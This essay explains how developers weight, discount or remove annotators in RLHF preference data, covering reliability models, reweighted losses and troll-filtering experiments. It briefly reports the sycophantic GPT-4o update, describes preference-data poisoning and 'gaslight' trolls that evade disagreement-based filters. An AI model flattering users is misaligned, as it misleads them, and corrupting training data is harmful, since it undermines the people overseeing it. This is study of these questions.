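# Giving some annotators and users less weight in AI preference data

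## What it means to give one contributor less weight

Preference data record people's judgements about which of several AI outputs is best. Developers use them to train chatbots and other language models. Many of the judgements come from annotators, people a company recruits, and usually pays, to compare outputs. Others come from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a finished product, or from members of the public who take part in a consultation. All of these people are contributors.

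Developers can give a contributor less weight by turning away their application, dropping them if their work looks careless, or multiplying the weight of all their judgments by a number below one. This number is called a person weight, and it ranges from 0, which removes the person's influence, to 1, which counts them in full. Carelessness is the easy case, but it is much less clear what a developer may do about someone who works carefully and holds political views that other people find repugnant.

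### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates it with a record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record holds the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

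A language model in use writes answers that nobody has compared, so engineers use the recorded comparisons to fit a reward model, a function r that gives any answer to any prompt a single score. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

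In the last step, the language model produces answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. An annotator's clicks can therefore affect answers to questions the annotator never saw. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, with a loss of the same family.

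### The weighted loss

Fitting a reward model means choosing r so as to make a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how badly the current scores match the choices people made. With person weights it reads:

L = Σ_a w_a · Σ_i −log σ( r(preferred_i) − r(rejected_i) )

The index a runs over the contributors, w_a is the person weight of contributor a, and the index i runs over the comparisons that contributor made. The two r terms are the current scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and σ turns the difference between them into the probability of the choice the contributor made. The −log turns that probability into a penalty that shrinks as the probability rises.

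If the chosen answer is already two points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13 and the comparison has little pull on the scores. If the chosen answer is two points behind, the penalty is about 2.13 and the pull is strong. A weight of 0.2 cuts the second penalty to about 0.43 and reduces the pull by the same factor. The weight applies to every comparison the person made, whatever the subject.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose a loss of this form, with a reliability score as w_a. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary objective. *PEBS* (2026) points out that this objective ignores the annotator's identity and fits an average rater who need not resemble any actual one. To use person weights, a developer has to record who made each judgement.

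Annotators with equal weights can also have unequal influence. Someone who makes 1,000 comparisons adds ten times as many terms to the sum as someone who makes 100. The format of the task matters too. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. They divided the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a long ranking counts for no more than a short one. Their stated reason was to stop the reward model from overfitting, but the division also gives each comparison in a long ranking less weight.

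Reweighting human feedback can change a finished system enough for ordinary users to notice. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT‑4o markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals, and that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. The update had added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check, and it began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. We can infer little from the episode about the effect of weighting any single person differently, because those weights applied to whole sources of feedback and several things changed at once.

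### Four places where unequal weight enters

The first way to give a contributor less weight is through recruitment. A person who isn't hired has a weight of zero without appearing in the formula. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. In social choice terms, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an aggregation rule that nobody has written down.

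Screening seems to have mattered little for the tasks in that project. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators without a screening test, and this second group preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the first. In a separate check, they split the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But most of the prompts were everyday writing requests, and Ouyang and colleagues said that inputs on which people disagree needed more study. A contributor's politics would be most likely to show on those inputs.

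Removal comes later, once an annotator has started work. It sets w_a to zero only if the developer also deletes the annotator's old judgements. If the developer just stops sending tasks, those judgements stay in the data at full weight. The annotator may not be able to tell which has happened, because the work stops in both cases.

Loss weighting is the graded version, with w_a anywhere between 0 and 1, or above 1 for someone the developer trusts more than the rest. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a parameter β multiplies the score difference inside σ. Under this formula, an annotator with a β near zero chooses almost at random, so their choices reveal very little about which answer is better.

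When several people judge the same pair, the developer merges their votes into one label before computing the loss. Under simple majority rule, a 3-to-2 vote and a 5-to-0 vote produce the same label, so the label doesn't record the disagreement in the first case. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object to this and weight in two stages. They first use a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and the likely right answers together. They then measure how far the reliable annotators agree on each pair, and give pairs with stronger agreement more weight in training. If all five annotators are equally reliable and the method's steepness setting is 1, the unanimous pair gets a multiplier of about 0.88 and the split pair about 0.51.

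Weights at this stage can also reverse a label. If two of the three majority voters in the earlier 3-to-2 vote each get a weight of 0.2, their side has 1.4 votes against 2, and the merged label flips. Someone who later inspects the training file will see the new label but no sign that weighting produced it. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different loss functions amount to different voting rules, so even a developer who applies no person weights has chosen how to count votes.

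### Discounting a label, a person or a group

Discounting a label affects only one of a contributor's judgements. Content exclusion means discounting a label because of what the judgement expresses, but developers can discount labels for other reasons too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest flagging items on which annotators tend to contradict themselves, then reviewing, revising or dropping those items for everybody. The second stage of Huang and colleagues' method also discounts particular comparisons, although it depends on scores for particular people.

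Giving a contributor less weight reduces the influence of their judgements across tasks, including judgements unrelated to the reason for the reduction.

Giving a group less weight affects people because they belong to a category, so it can apply to someone who has not yet judged anything. *Jury Learning* (2022) provides a tool for this. It models each annotator in a dataset of toxicity ratings separately, so the classifier's user can choose which people or groups determine its verdicts, and in what proportion. Its results also show how much the make-up of a small panel matters. On comments with ten ratings each, predictions that took account of who the ten raters were had an average error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a conventional model that ignored identity.

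A group weight can raise a group's influence as well as lower it. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when a pool has a majority and a minority with sharply different preferences, a developer may have reason, on some views of what annotation is for, to weight votes by group membership before adding them up. An ideology weight is hard to classify as either personal or group-based, because the developer would infer it from one individual's answers but apply it because of opinions that the individual shares with many others.

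### Conduct grounds and viewpoint grounds

Contributors can be discounted on conduct grounds, meaning what they did in the task, such as clicking at random, or on viewpoint grounds, meaning the values or political opinions they hold. Some cases are plainly about conduct because no political outlook explains them. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

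Even so, inconsistency is not a strong reason to give an annotator less weight. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores to about a third of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that such contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and they trace many of the contradictions to opinions that people form on the spot. An annotator who changes their mind about whether a cautious answer is balanced or evasive has done nothing wrong.

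Giving people less weight because of their conduct does not always have neutral effects. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filtered only for consistency, without considering anyone's values, would therefore get stricter harm ratings.

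Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted inconsistency, and found that they explained little or none of it, though small effects remain possible. If that result holds in other datasets, nobody can defend weighting workers by ideology as an easy way to catch careless ones.

An annotator who keeps giving unexpected answers is harder to classify. Coyne writes that developers must decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Such responses can come from carelessness or from values that the rest of the pool does not share. A developer who looks only at the rate of disagreement cannot tell which of these is the reason for removing someone.

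### One hundred judgements

Suppose a contributor has made 100 judgements. Ninety-five are about ordinary things, such as which recipe is clearer or which summary leaves out less. In the other five, the contributor picks answers arguing that members of some religion should lose the right to vote. The choices alone would be weak evidence of what the contributor wants, since people also choose an answer because it is better written. So suppose the contributor's written comments make clear that the five judgements express a wish to deny others equal rights.

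| Operation | Left of the 95 unobjectionable judgements | Left of the 5 objectionable judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Content exclusion | 95 | 0 |
| Person weight of 0.2 | 19 | 1 |
| Person weight of 0 | 0 | 0 |

Content exclusion removes the five objectionable judgements and keeps the other 95. Giving the person a weight of 0.2 instead leaves the influence of 20 full judgements, one of them objectionable. It removes the equivalent of 80 judgements, 76 of them unobjectionable. The objectionable share of what remains is still 5%, and lowering the weight further does not change it. To reduce the objectionable influence to a tenth of one judgement, the developer would need a weight of 0.02, which would leave the 95 unobjectionable judgements with the combined influence of fewer than two.

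These figures count multipliers in the loss. The effect on the finished model would also depend on what other contributors said about similar answers. The example also favours content exclusion by assuming that somebody has found all five. If a reviewer has seen only a sample of the person's work, there may be more. The outlook behind the five might also affect some of the 95, such as a choice between two summaries of a news story about that religion, in a way that no reviewer would notice. A defender of person weights would have to rely on considerations like these, because on the arithmetic alone the weight does worse in both columns of the table.

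If an annotator expresses a wish to deny others equal rights in five judgements, does a developer have a reason to discount that person's judgements about recipes and summaries too? People may also have standing, which is a claim to have their judgement counted because of who they are rather than because it is accurate. If they do, does a weight of 0.2 take away some of that standing?

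## Statistical models that infer each annotator's reliability

To set a weight such as 0.2, a developer has to estimate how reliable the annotator is. If the developer knows the right answers to some questions, they can check how often each annotator gets them right. But preference data rarely comes with right answers, and working them out requires knowing which annotators to trust, which itself depends on knowing the right answers. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem and a common way to handle it, which is to guess either the answers or the annotators' reliability, use that guess to estimate the other, and repeat until the estimates settle.

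Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic model of this kind in 1979. It gives each annotator a reliability score, which estimates how often their labels match the ones the model infers to be correct. Recent methods for language models build on this idea.

### The Dawid–Skene procedure

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each compare the same ten pairs of answers. All three agree on four pairs. Ana disagrees with the other two on one pair, Ben on another, and Cleo on the remaining four.

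1. Guess the true label of each pair. The majority vote will do as a first guess.
2. Score each annotator against the guess. Ana and Ben each match it on nine pairs and get 0.9. Cleo matches it on six and gets 0.6.
3. Work out the true labels again, giving more say to people with higher scores. Where Ana and Ben outvote Cleo, the probability that they are right is now 98%. Where Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, it is only 60%, because Ana's and Ben's votes cancel out and Cleo's adds little.
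4. Score everyone against these probabilities, and repeat. Cleo drops to 0.52, then to 0.51, and settles at 0.5, the score a coin would get.

Cleo gets that score because Ana and Ben agree on eight pairs, and she sides with them on only four of those. The calculation doesn't use the content of the pairs, so she would get the same score whether she clicked at random or carefully considered four political questions and disagreed.

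The full procedure replaces the single score with a table for each annotator, called a confusion matrix. Huang and colleagues use one for preference pairs with three possible labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie. Each row stands for a true label, each column stands for a label the annotator might give, and the entries are probabilities. Someone who avoids taking sides has high numbers in the tie column. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the three entries for correct labels.

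Each round fits the observed labels at least as well as the round before, but the loop can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. The formula also multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent for a given true label. If Ana and Ben share a political outlook, they will often agree for that reason alone, but the procedure will still count their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence against Cleo.

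### MACE: knowing or spamming

Hovy and colleagues built MACE for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where some workers click through quickly to earn more. In their statistical model, each annotator has a probability θ of knowing the right answer for an item and giving it. Otherwise the annotator spams, picking a label out of habit whatever the item, such as always choosing the first option. A loop like the one above estimates θ and the habit for each annotator.

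This leaves out annotators who try but get the answer wrong or disagree. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but they accepted the simplification to focus the model on labels unrelated to the right answer. One version also assumes in advance that most annotators have a θ close to 0 or 1, because they thought almost nobody tries only a little. In this model, a spammer's label carries no information about the right answer, so the lowest weight an annotator can get is zero.

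They tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. MACE's labels were right 93% of the time on whether one text follows from another, against 90% for majority vote. On the order of events the figures were 94% and 93%, and on the meaning of words both methods reached 99%. MACE had a larger advantage in ranking the annotators. With the extra assumption about θ, its scores for annotators correlated at 0.90 or higher with their true accuracy on all three tasks. The simpler measure, how often an annotator agrees with the others, correlated at 0.73 to 0.81.

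Hovy and colleagues also object to dropping the annotators who agree least with everyone else, because removing the worst outlier always raises agreement among those who remain, however good the outlier's work was. A developer who goes by agreement therefore has no reason to stop until one annotator is left. MACE instead keeps all annotators in the data and lowers the influence of the less reliable ones.

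### What one vote is worth

An annotator with reliability η picks the first answer in a pair with probability η if it is better and 1 − η if it is not, so a vote for that answer multiplies the odds that it is better by η/(1 − η). With several annotators, these factors multiply and their logarithms add, which gives each vote a weight of log(η/(1 − η)). If both answers were equally likely to be better before the votes, the one with the larger total weight is now more likely to be better.

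A vote at reliability 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and a vote at 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. One annotator at 0.9 therefore outvotes five at 0.6, whose weights add up to 2.03. At 0.5 the weight is zero. At 0.3 it is −0.85, so a vote for the first answer counts in favour of the second. This makes sense for pure prediction, because someone who is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 70% of the time. But a consistent dissenter loses most of their influence as their reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the rest by 0.5. Below that, each of their votes counts for the answer they rejected.

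Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, bring this weight into preference training. They estimate a reliability η for each annotator and, for each label, a confidence w that the label is correct. Rearranged, their formula reads:

w = σ( s + log(η/(1 − η)) )

Here s is the lead that the language model in training currently gives to the answer the annotator chose. The probability that the chosen answer is better, going by the language model alone, is p = σ(s). The loss for one comparison is then:

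−[ w · log p + (1 − w) · log(1 − p) ]

Setting w, the confidence in a label, to 1 gives the ordinary loss. After each batch of comparisons, the software moves η, an annotator's estimated reliability, towards the average w of their labels in that batch. An annotator whose labels keep getting low confidence is therefore treated as less reliable in the next round.

With this loss, a training step changes s in proportion to w − p. The step moves the language model towards the annotator's choice if w is greater than p, and away from it if w is smaller. The table shows this for a label to which the model assigns a probability of about 0.5 and for one to which it assigns a low probability.

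| Annotator | Vote weight | Pull of a label with p = 0.5 | Pull of a label with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, anyone | none | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| η = 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| η = 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| η = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| η = 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

A surprising label from an annotator with a reliability score of 0.6 has about a twentieth of the influence it would have under the ordinary loss, and less than half the influence of the same annotator's unsurprising labels. Annotators with middling scores therefore lose the most influence on the comparisons where they contribute something unexpected.

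### Reliability scores in preference training

Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several people to judge the same item. *RE-PO* needs only one label per pair, which suits most preference datasets, because it compares each label with the preferences of the language model being trained. But this means an annotator's score falls when their choices go against what the model has come to prefer. *RE-PO* acknowledges that the method could place high confidence in incorrect labels if the model started out badly misaligned. It also proves that an annotator's estimated reliability converges to the true value, provided the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In a test with artificial noise, where GPT-4o's labels served as the truth, the estimates stayed close to the real noise level.

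In their best-known result, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), rose from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark uses a language model to judge how often a system's answers beat those of a reference system, with a correction for length. The result is weaker evidence for weighting individual annotators than it looks, because the training data did not record who made each judgement and Cao and colleagues treated all of it as the work of one imaginary annotator. The score also depended on a starting value of 0.9 for reliability. The three other starting values they tried gave scores between 30.9% and 31.4%, gains of less than 3 points.

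The more relevant test used MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 human annotators. With a separate score for each annotator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and the Mistral model rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar with a second automatic judge. Most annotators ended with scores near 1, and a minority with scores well below that.

Huang and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, using their own two-stage method. It raised the score of the Llama model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3% on the same benchmark. When they removed the reliability estimation and only weighted pairs by agreement, the score fell to 35.8%, so most of the improvement depended on estimating annotators' reliability. Their largest gain on MultiPref was 7 points, for a Qwen model trained with a variant of DPO. A few other combinations of model and training method did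 slightly worse on a second, harder benchmark.

Huang and colleagues also found that most of the lowest-scoring annotators, those below 0.4, had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who used 0.4 as a cut-off would have removed people for being new or for working short hours. The records in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, didn't identify annotators, so they used the position of each judgement in the record instead. They still saw gains, but a score for "position three" doesn't measure any particular person's reliability.

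The method also removes disputed comparisons, because training uses only pairs with a winner. Simple voting produced a tie on 12% of the MultiPref pairs, while the reliability model produced one on 29%. Many pairs that had a majority winner were therefore dropped, which discarded the judgments of everyone who compared them, including annotators with excellent scores.

None of these experiments shows why the low-scoring annotators disagreed with the rest. AlpacaEval 2 relies on one automatic judge with one standard of quality, so its scores would improve in the same way whether the weights reduced the influence of careless annotators or of annotators with minority preferences that differ from that standard.

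### Zero influence and reversed votes

The methods differ in how far down a person can go. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, set the floor at zero, as MACE does. They fine-tune language models on questions with a fixed list of K possible answers, a different task from learning preferences. For each annotator they learn an expertise value β between 0 and 1, and they model the probability of an observed label as:

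β · P(label) + (1 − β)/K

P(label) is the probability the language model assigns to that label, and 1/K is the probability of choosing it by random guessing. The loss is the negative logarithm of the whole expression. It equals the ordinary loss when β = 1, but when β = 0 the label is treated as a random guess and the language model learns nothing from it.

The method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points on three crowd-labeled datasets where annotator quality varied widely. Ghiasvand and colleagues had increased that variation by selecting the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool of annotators. On a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality, the method performed about the same as the best alternative.

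They also found that it is hard to tell an expert from a guesser when there are only two possible answers. On a two-answer test, an annotator who was right 90% of the time got a β of 0.28, though the annotators were still ranked in the right order. This matters for preference data because comparisons usually have two options, and a developer who read 0.28 as an accuracy rate would dismiss the best annotator in the pool.

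*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference between two rewards by a trust parameter α for each expert, much as Liu and colleagues do with β, but allows α to fall below zero. Training adjusts the trust parameters together with a reward model that all the experts share. An expert whose choices fit the shared rewards gets a positive α, one who chooses at random gets an α near zero, and one who keeps choosing the lower-reward option gets a negative α. A negative α makes the reward model learn from the opposite of what that expert chose.

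The experiments used simulated experts and robot control tasks. In one task, a robot arm had to push an object into a target area. Three experts gave correct preferences and one always gave the reverse. Training with equal weights failed, while the method with trust parameters performed almost as well as training on the true reward. The method also reversed the hostile expert's votes, so it could learn from that quarter of the data, which a filter would have discarded.

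The outcome depends on whether reliable or hostile annotators are in the majority. On a walking task with three reliable experts and two hostile ones, the robot's score rose from 65 with 500 comparisons to 954 with 10,000. With two reliable and three hostile, it fell from 36 to 14 over the same range. Hosseini and colleagues help to explain this by proving that reversing every reward and the sign of every α leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The labels alone therefore can't determine which camp is right and which has everything backwards.

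The Dawid–Skene procedure has the same weakness. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Training on the labels the procedure inferred gave 19% accuracy on a set of science questions, compared with 45% for training that ignored who had labelled what. The two unreliable annotators had set the consensus, so the procedure rated the accurate annotator lower for disagreeing with them.

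### The case for weighting

A strong argument for these methods is that equal weights can do harm. A fast worker who clicks at random can outweigh several careful ones, so everyone who later uses the system gets worse answers. That includes people with minority views, whose careful judgements are also diluted by the random clicks.

Ignoring differences in annotators' reliability can make a model much less accurate. Ghiasvand and colleagues trained a language model to recognise personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, using one label per comment from a pool in which half the workers did barely better than chance. Accuracy was 84.7% when training ignored the workers' identities, 92.4% when it included learning an expertise value for each worker, and 96.3% when it used the reference answers instead. In a harsher simulation with one good annotator and nine bad ones, learning expertise values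 raised accuracy on the science questions from 21% to 53%.

Deliberate attacks strengthen the case for giving some annotators less weight. Hosseini and colleagues cite an attack on language-model preference data that required corrupting only 5% of the labels. A company that collects thumbs-up clicks from anonymous users cannot assume that everyone means well. Lowering a person's weight is also milder than banning them, since it keeps some of their contribution and the weight can rise again if their work improves.

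It is harder to establish how much ordinary preference data needs this protection. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Hosseini and colleagues cite research that finds legitimate disagreement, from ambiguous tasks or differing perspectives, in more than 30% of preference examples. Both figures could include many of the same pairs. Disagreement over those pairs is an error to correct only if they have a correct answer, and otherwise it is a difference of opinion to respect.

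### One correct answer per item

All the methods in this section assume that every comparison has a noise-free preference behind it, which is the label that would result if nobody made annotation errors. Cao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Any label that differs from the noise-free preference is by definition an error, and the rest of the mathematics, including the reliability scores and the reversed votes, follows from that definition.

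The assumption is reasonable for many comparisons, such as those that depend on whether a program passes its tests or whether a city is a country's capital. Even when the question is partly one of taste, some labels are plainly mistakes. Cao and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asked for a topic code and nothing else. The answer labeled as better in the dataset gave the right code, followed by a long string of unrelated problems, some of them answered wrongly. Few people would defend that label, and their method gave it a confidence of 0.037.

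When interpreting a reliability score, it helps to ask whether anyone could check the answers without counting how many annotators chose each one. Hovy and colleagues knew that low MACE scores belonged to inaccurate people because experts had already answered the same questions. No such check exists for questions like when abortion should be legal or whether a joke about a religion is acceptable. The only evidence about an annotator is then how well they agree with the other annotators or with the language model, so the reliability score measures conformity.

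The designers of these models acknowledge, to varying degrees, that annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Huang and colleagues write that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response, and they describe their inferred label as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that they aim to recover a reference answer and leave the modelling of diverse opinion to others. Hosseini and colleagues note that diverse preferences are natural in language-model training but typically not a concern in robotics, where they ran their tests. But the calculation is the same however the inferred label is described, so an annotator who departs from it is still rated less reliable, just as if they had got a fact wrong.

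If a statistical model takes the pool's majority answer as true, an annotator's weight can depend on their mix of tasks even when their opinions and care stay the same. For example, a careful annotator might agree with the majority on every ordinary comparison and disagree on every political one. If 10 of their 100 comparisons are political, their reliability is 0.9 and their vote weight is 2.20. If 40 are political, their reliability falls to 0.6 and their weight to 0.41. If 70 are political, their reliability falls to 0.3 and their votes count in reverse, even on the 30 ordinary comparisons, where nobody disputes their judgement.

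Separate scores for separate topics would prevent the worst of this. One version of Ghiasvand and colleagues' method learns an expertise value for each annotator on each task, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust vary with context. The annotator's 30 ordinary judgements would then keep their full weight, but the 70 political ones would still count as errors because the model would still assume that each pair has one true answer. Avoiding that requires a different kind of model, such as NUTMEG, which is designed to separate noise from consistent disagreement between groups.

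## Experiments on removing people and removing labels

A developer can use reliability scores to drop the labels that look wrong, drop every user who has too many of them, or do both. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested these options at Meta. Their experiment is several years old and used a small classifier, but it directly compares removing users with removing labels.

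### Suspect labels, whole users or both

Ju and colleagues trained a classifier on only 200 chat messages to tell safe messages from offensive ones. They divided messages with known correct labels among simulated users, giving each user about ten. Half of the users were helpers, who always labelled correctly, and half were trolls. A standard troll flipped 80% of its labels, so about 40% of the training labels were wrong. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages and gave equal weight to errors on safe and offensive ones.

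The filters share most of their steps:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. Train a classifier on all parts but one and have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat until every message has a prediction.
2. Mark a label as suspect if the prediction disagrees with it.
3. Remove the suspect labels, or remove every label from any user whose share of suspect labels exceeds a threshold. The combined method removes the worst users and then the suspect labels of everyone else.
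4. Train the final classifier on whatever remains.

Suppose the threshold is 50%. Whole-user removal discards all ten labels from a user with six suspect ones, but none from a user with four suspect labels out of ten. The combined method discards the second user's four suspect labels.

The table gives the error rates. For the last column, Ju and colleagues knew who the trolls were and removed all their data.

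| Trolls (half of the users) | No filter | Suspect labels removed | Whole users removed | Both | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone is a helper | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard: flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master: the same, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy: label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe: call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
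| Unsafe: call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight: call difficult offensive messages safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Removing whole users did no better than removing suspect labels against any of the six kinds of troll, and did worse against four. Ju and colleagues explain that trolls get some labels right, and removing the person discards those correct labels too. Their main conclusion is that methods that look at users work best. This holds for the combined method, which considers a person's record and also judges each of their labels, but not for whole-user removal alone.

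The first row shows what happens when there are no trolls to find. Every user was a helper with perfect labels, so every removal was a mistake. Whole-user removal raised the error from 4% to 6%.

The combined method was also imprecise. With standard trolls, it removed 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. It still had the lowest error, because the benefit of removing so many bad labels outweighed the loss of good ones. A low error rate in the finished classifier therefore doesn't show that a filter judged the contributors accurately.

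Ju and colleagues tried a graded method as well, which scores each label by:

α · f(label) + (1 − α) · (average f of the same user's other labels)

f is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, and α sets how much the label counts relative to the user's record. The filter removes labels that score below a cut-off. Suppose α and the cut-off are both 0.5, and the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.3. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the label scores 0.6 and the filter keeps it. If they average 0.5, the label scores 0.4 and the filter removes it. The filter can therefore keep a judgement from one person and remove the same judgement from another, much as a person weight would make it count for more or less depending on who gave it.

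The graded method reduced the error to 15% with standard trolls and did not increase it when there were no trolls. It also beat label-by-label scoring at spotting bad messages in a small sample from a real chatbot, although the majority opinion of three crowdworkers decided which of those messages were bad.

### Trolls that agree with the classifier

All of the removal methods failed on gaslight trolls. These trolls send only offensive messages that are hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and label them safe. The helpers send ordinary messages, so the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of these harder messages. A classifier trained on this data learns little that contradicts the trolls' labels, so few of them look suspect. Label-by-label removal caught only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of the examples it removed were not from trolls.

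Surprisingly, removing whole users raised the error from 21% to 38%, even though it removed 63% of the trolls' examples and nothing from honest users. Removing all the troll data lowered the error to 5%, so removing most of it should have helped too. Ju and colleagues suggest that the missing examples and the one-sided labels are part of the problem, but this doesn't explain why removing most of the troll data was worse than removing none.

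The failure matters for any filter based on disagreement. Someone who knows what the classifier cannot detect can corrupt the data and still keep a good record, while an honest contributor whose labels differ from the classifier's predictions will get a poor one.

### When the trolls are the majority

Filters of this kind also assume that honest users set the pattern and trolls deviate from it. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. He gave each of 200 messages to 5 users from a pool of 50, so each user labelled about 20. In the hardest setting, 90% of the users were trolls.

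Ilagan's method, latent class analysis, works much like the Dawid–Skene procedure. It sorts the messages into two clusters and estimates how often each user says "safe" in each. Here too, the labels alone don't determine which side is right, so Ilagan assumes that most messages are safe and treats the larger cluster as the safe one. The method then keeps every user and in effect reverses the trolls' labels.

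When 90% of the users were "diligent" trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. Only about 14% of the labels in that setting are right, so by simple probability a majority vote of five would be right for about 2% of messages. When the trolls labelled at random instead, latent class analysis was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority voting, because random labels contain no pattern to reverse. Ilagan concludes that diligent trolls are as valuable as helpers and should stay in the data.

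He did not have the computing power to run the Meta filters, so he could not compare the two approaches directly. His method could also exclude honest people, because it can only fit users who have given both labels at least once. Anyone who has never called a message unsafe must therefore be removed before the analysis starts. That would include trolls who call everything safe, but also someone who sincerely thinks that none of the 20 messages was offensive.

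### Simulated trolls and people with unpopular values

In a simulation, researchers know the correct label for every message, so they can measure how much damage wrong labels do and how many of them a filter finds. In both experiments, a troll is a user designed to give wrong labels, while honest users rarely or never give them.

Neither simulation therefore includes an honest person who disagrees, so the error rates in the table can't measure how often a filter would remove one. They also can't show whether removing such a person would make the finished classifier worse, because the test counts every departure from the reference labels as an error.

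Some of the simulated trolls would be hard to tell from real people with strong views. A safe troll calls everything safe, and so might a contributor who believes that chatbots should never refuse an insult. An unsafe troll gives the same labels as somebody who finds all rude language harmful. The filters use only the labels and the text, so they have to treat the troll and the sincere contributor alike in both cases.

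People with unpopular values differ from trolls in other respects. The standard troll flips labels on every subject, while a person with repugnant political opinions may judge recipes and summaries like anyone else. Suppose a filter marked as suspect only the five objectionable judgements out of 100 from the contributor described earlier. The contributor would stay far below any plausible threshold for removal, but label-by-label filtering would remove those five judgements. The result would look like content exclusion, but the filter would have removed the judgements because they were unexpected, and it would be just as likely to remove an unpopular judgement in defence of equal rights.

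As with reliability scores, the mix of tasks would matter. On a project about religion and voting, removing this person entirely could also discard their harmless judgements.

Reversing votes is even less suitable than removing them when people have unpopular values. Reversing the label corrects it if a troll has deliberately called an insult safe, but if a contributor sincerely finds a religious joke acceptable, it adds a vote for a view that this person rejects. Ilagan's outside assumption also has no obvious counterpart here, because knowing that most chatbot messages are safe doesn't help to decide which side is right about abortion.

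### Filters tested on real annotators

To find out whom filters remove, researchers need data from real people and an independent record of who was careless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that were available and had the necessary information. Most research teams delete suspected spammers' work or lose it over time.

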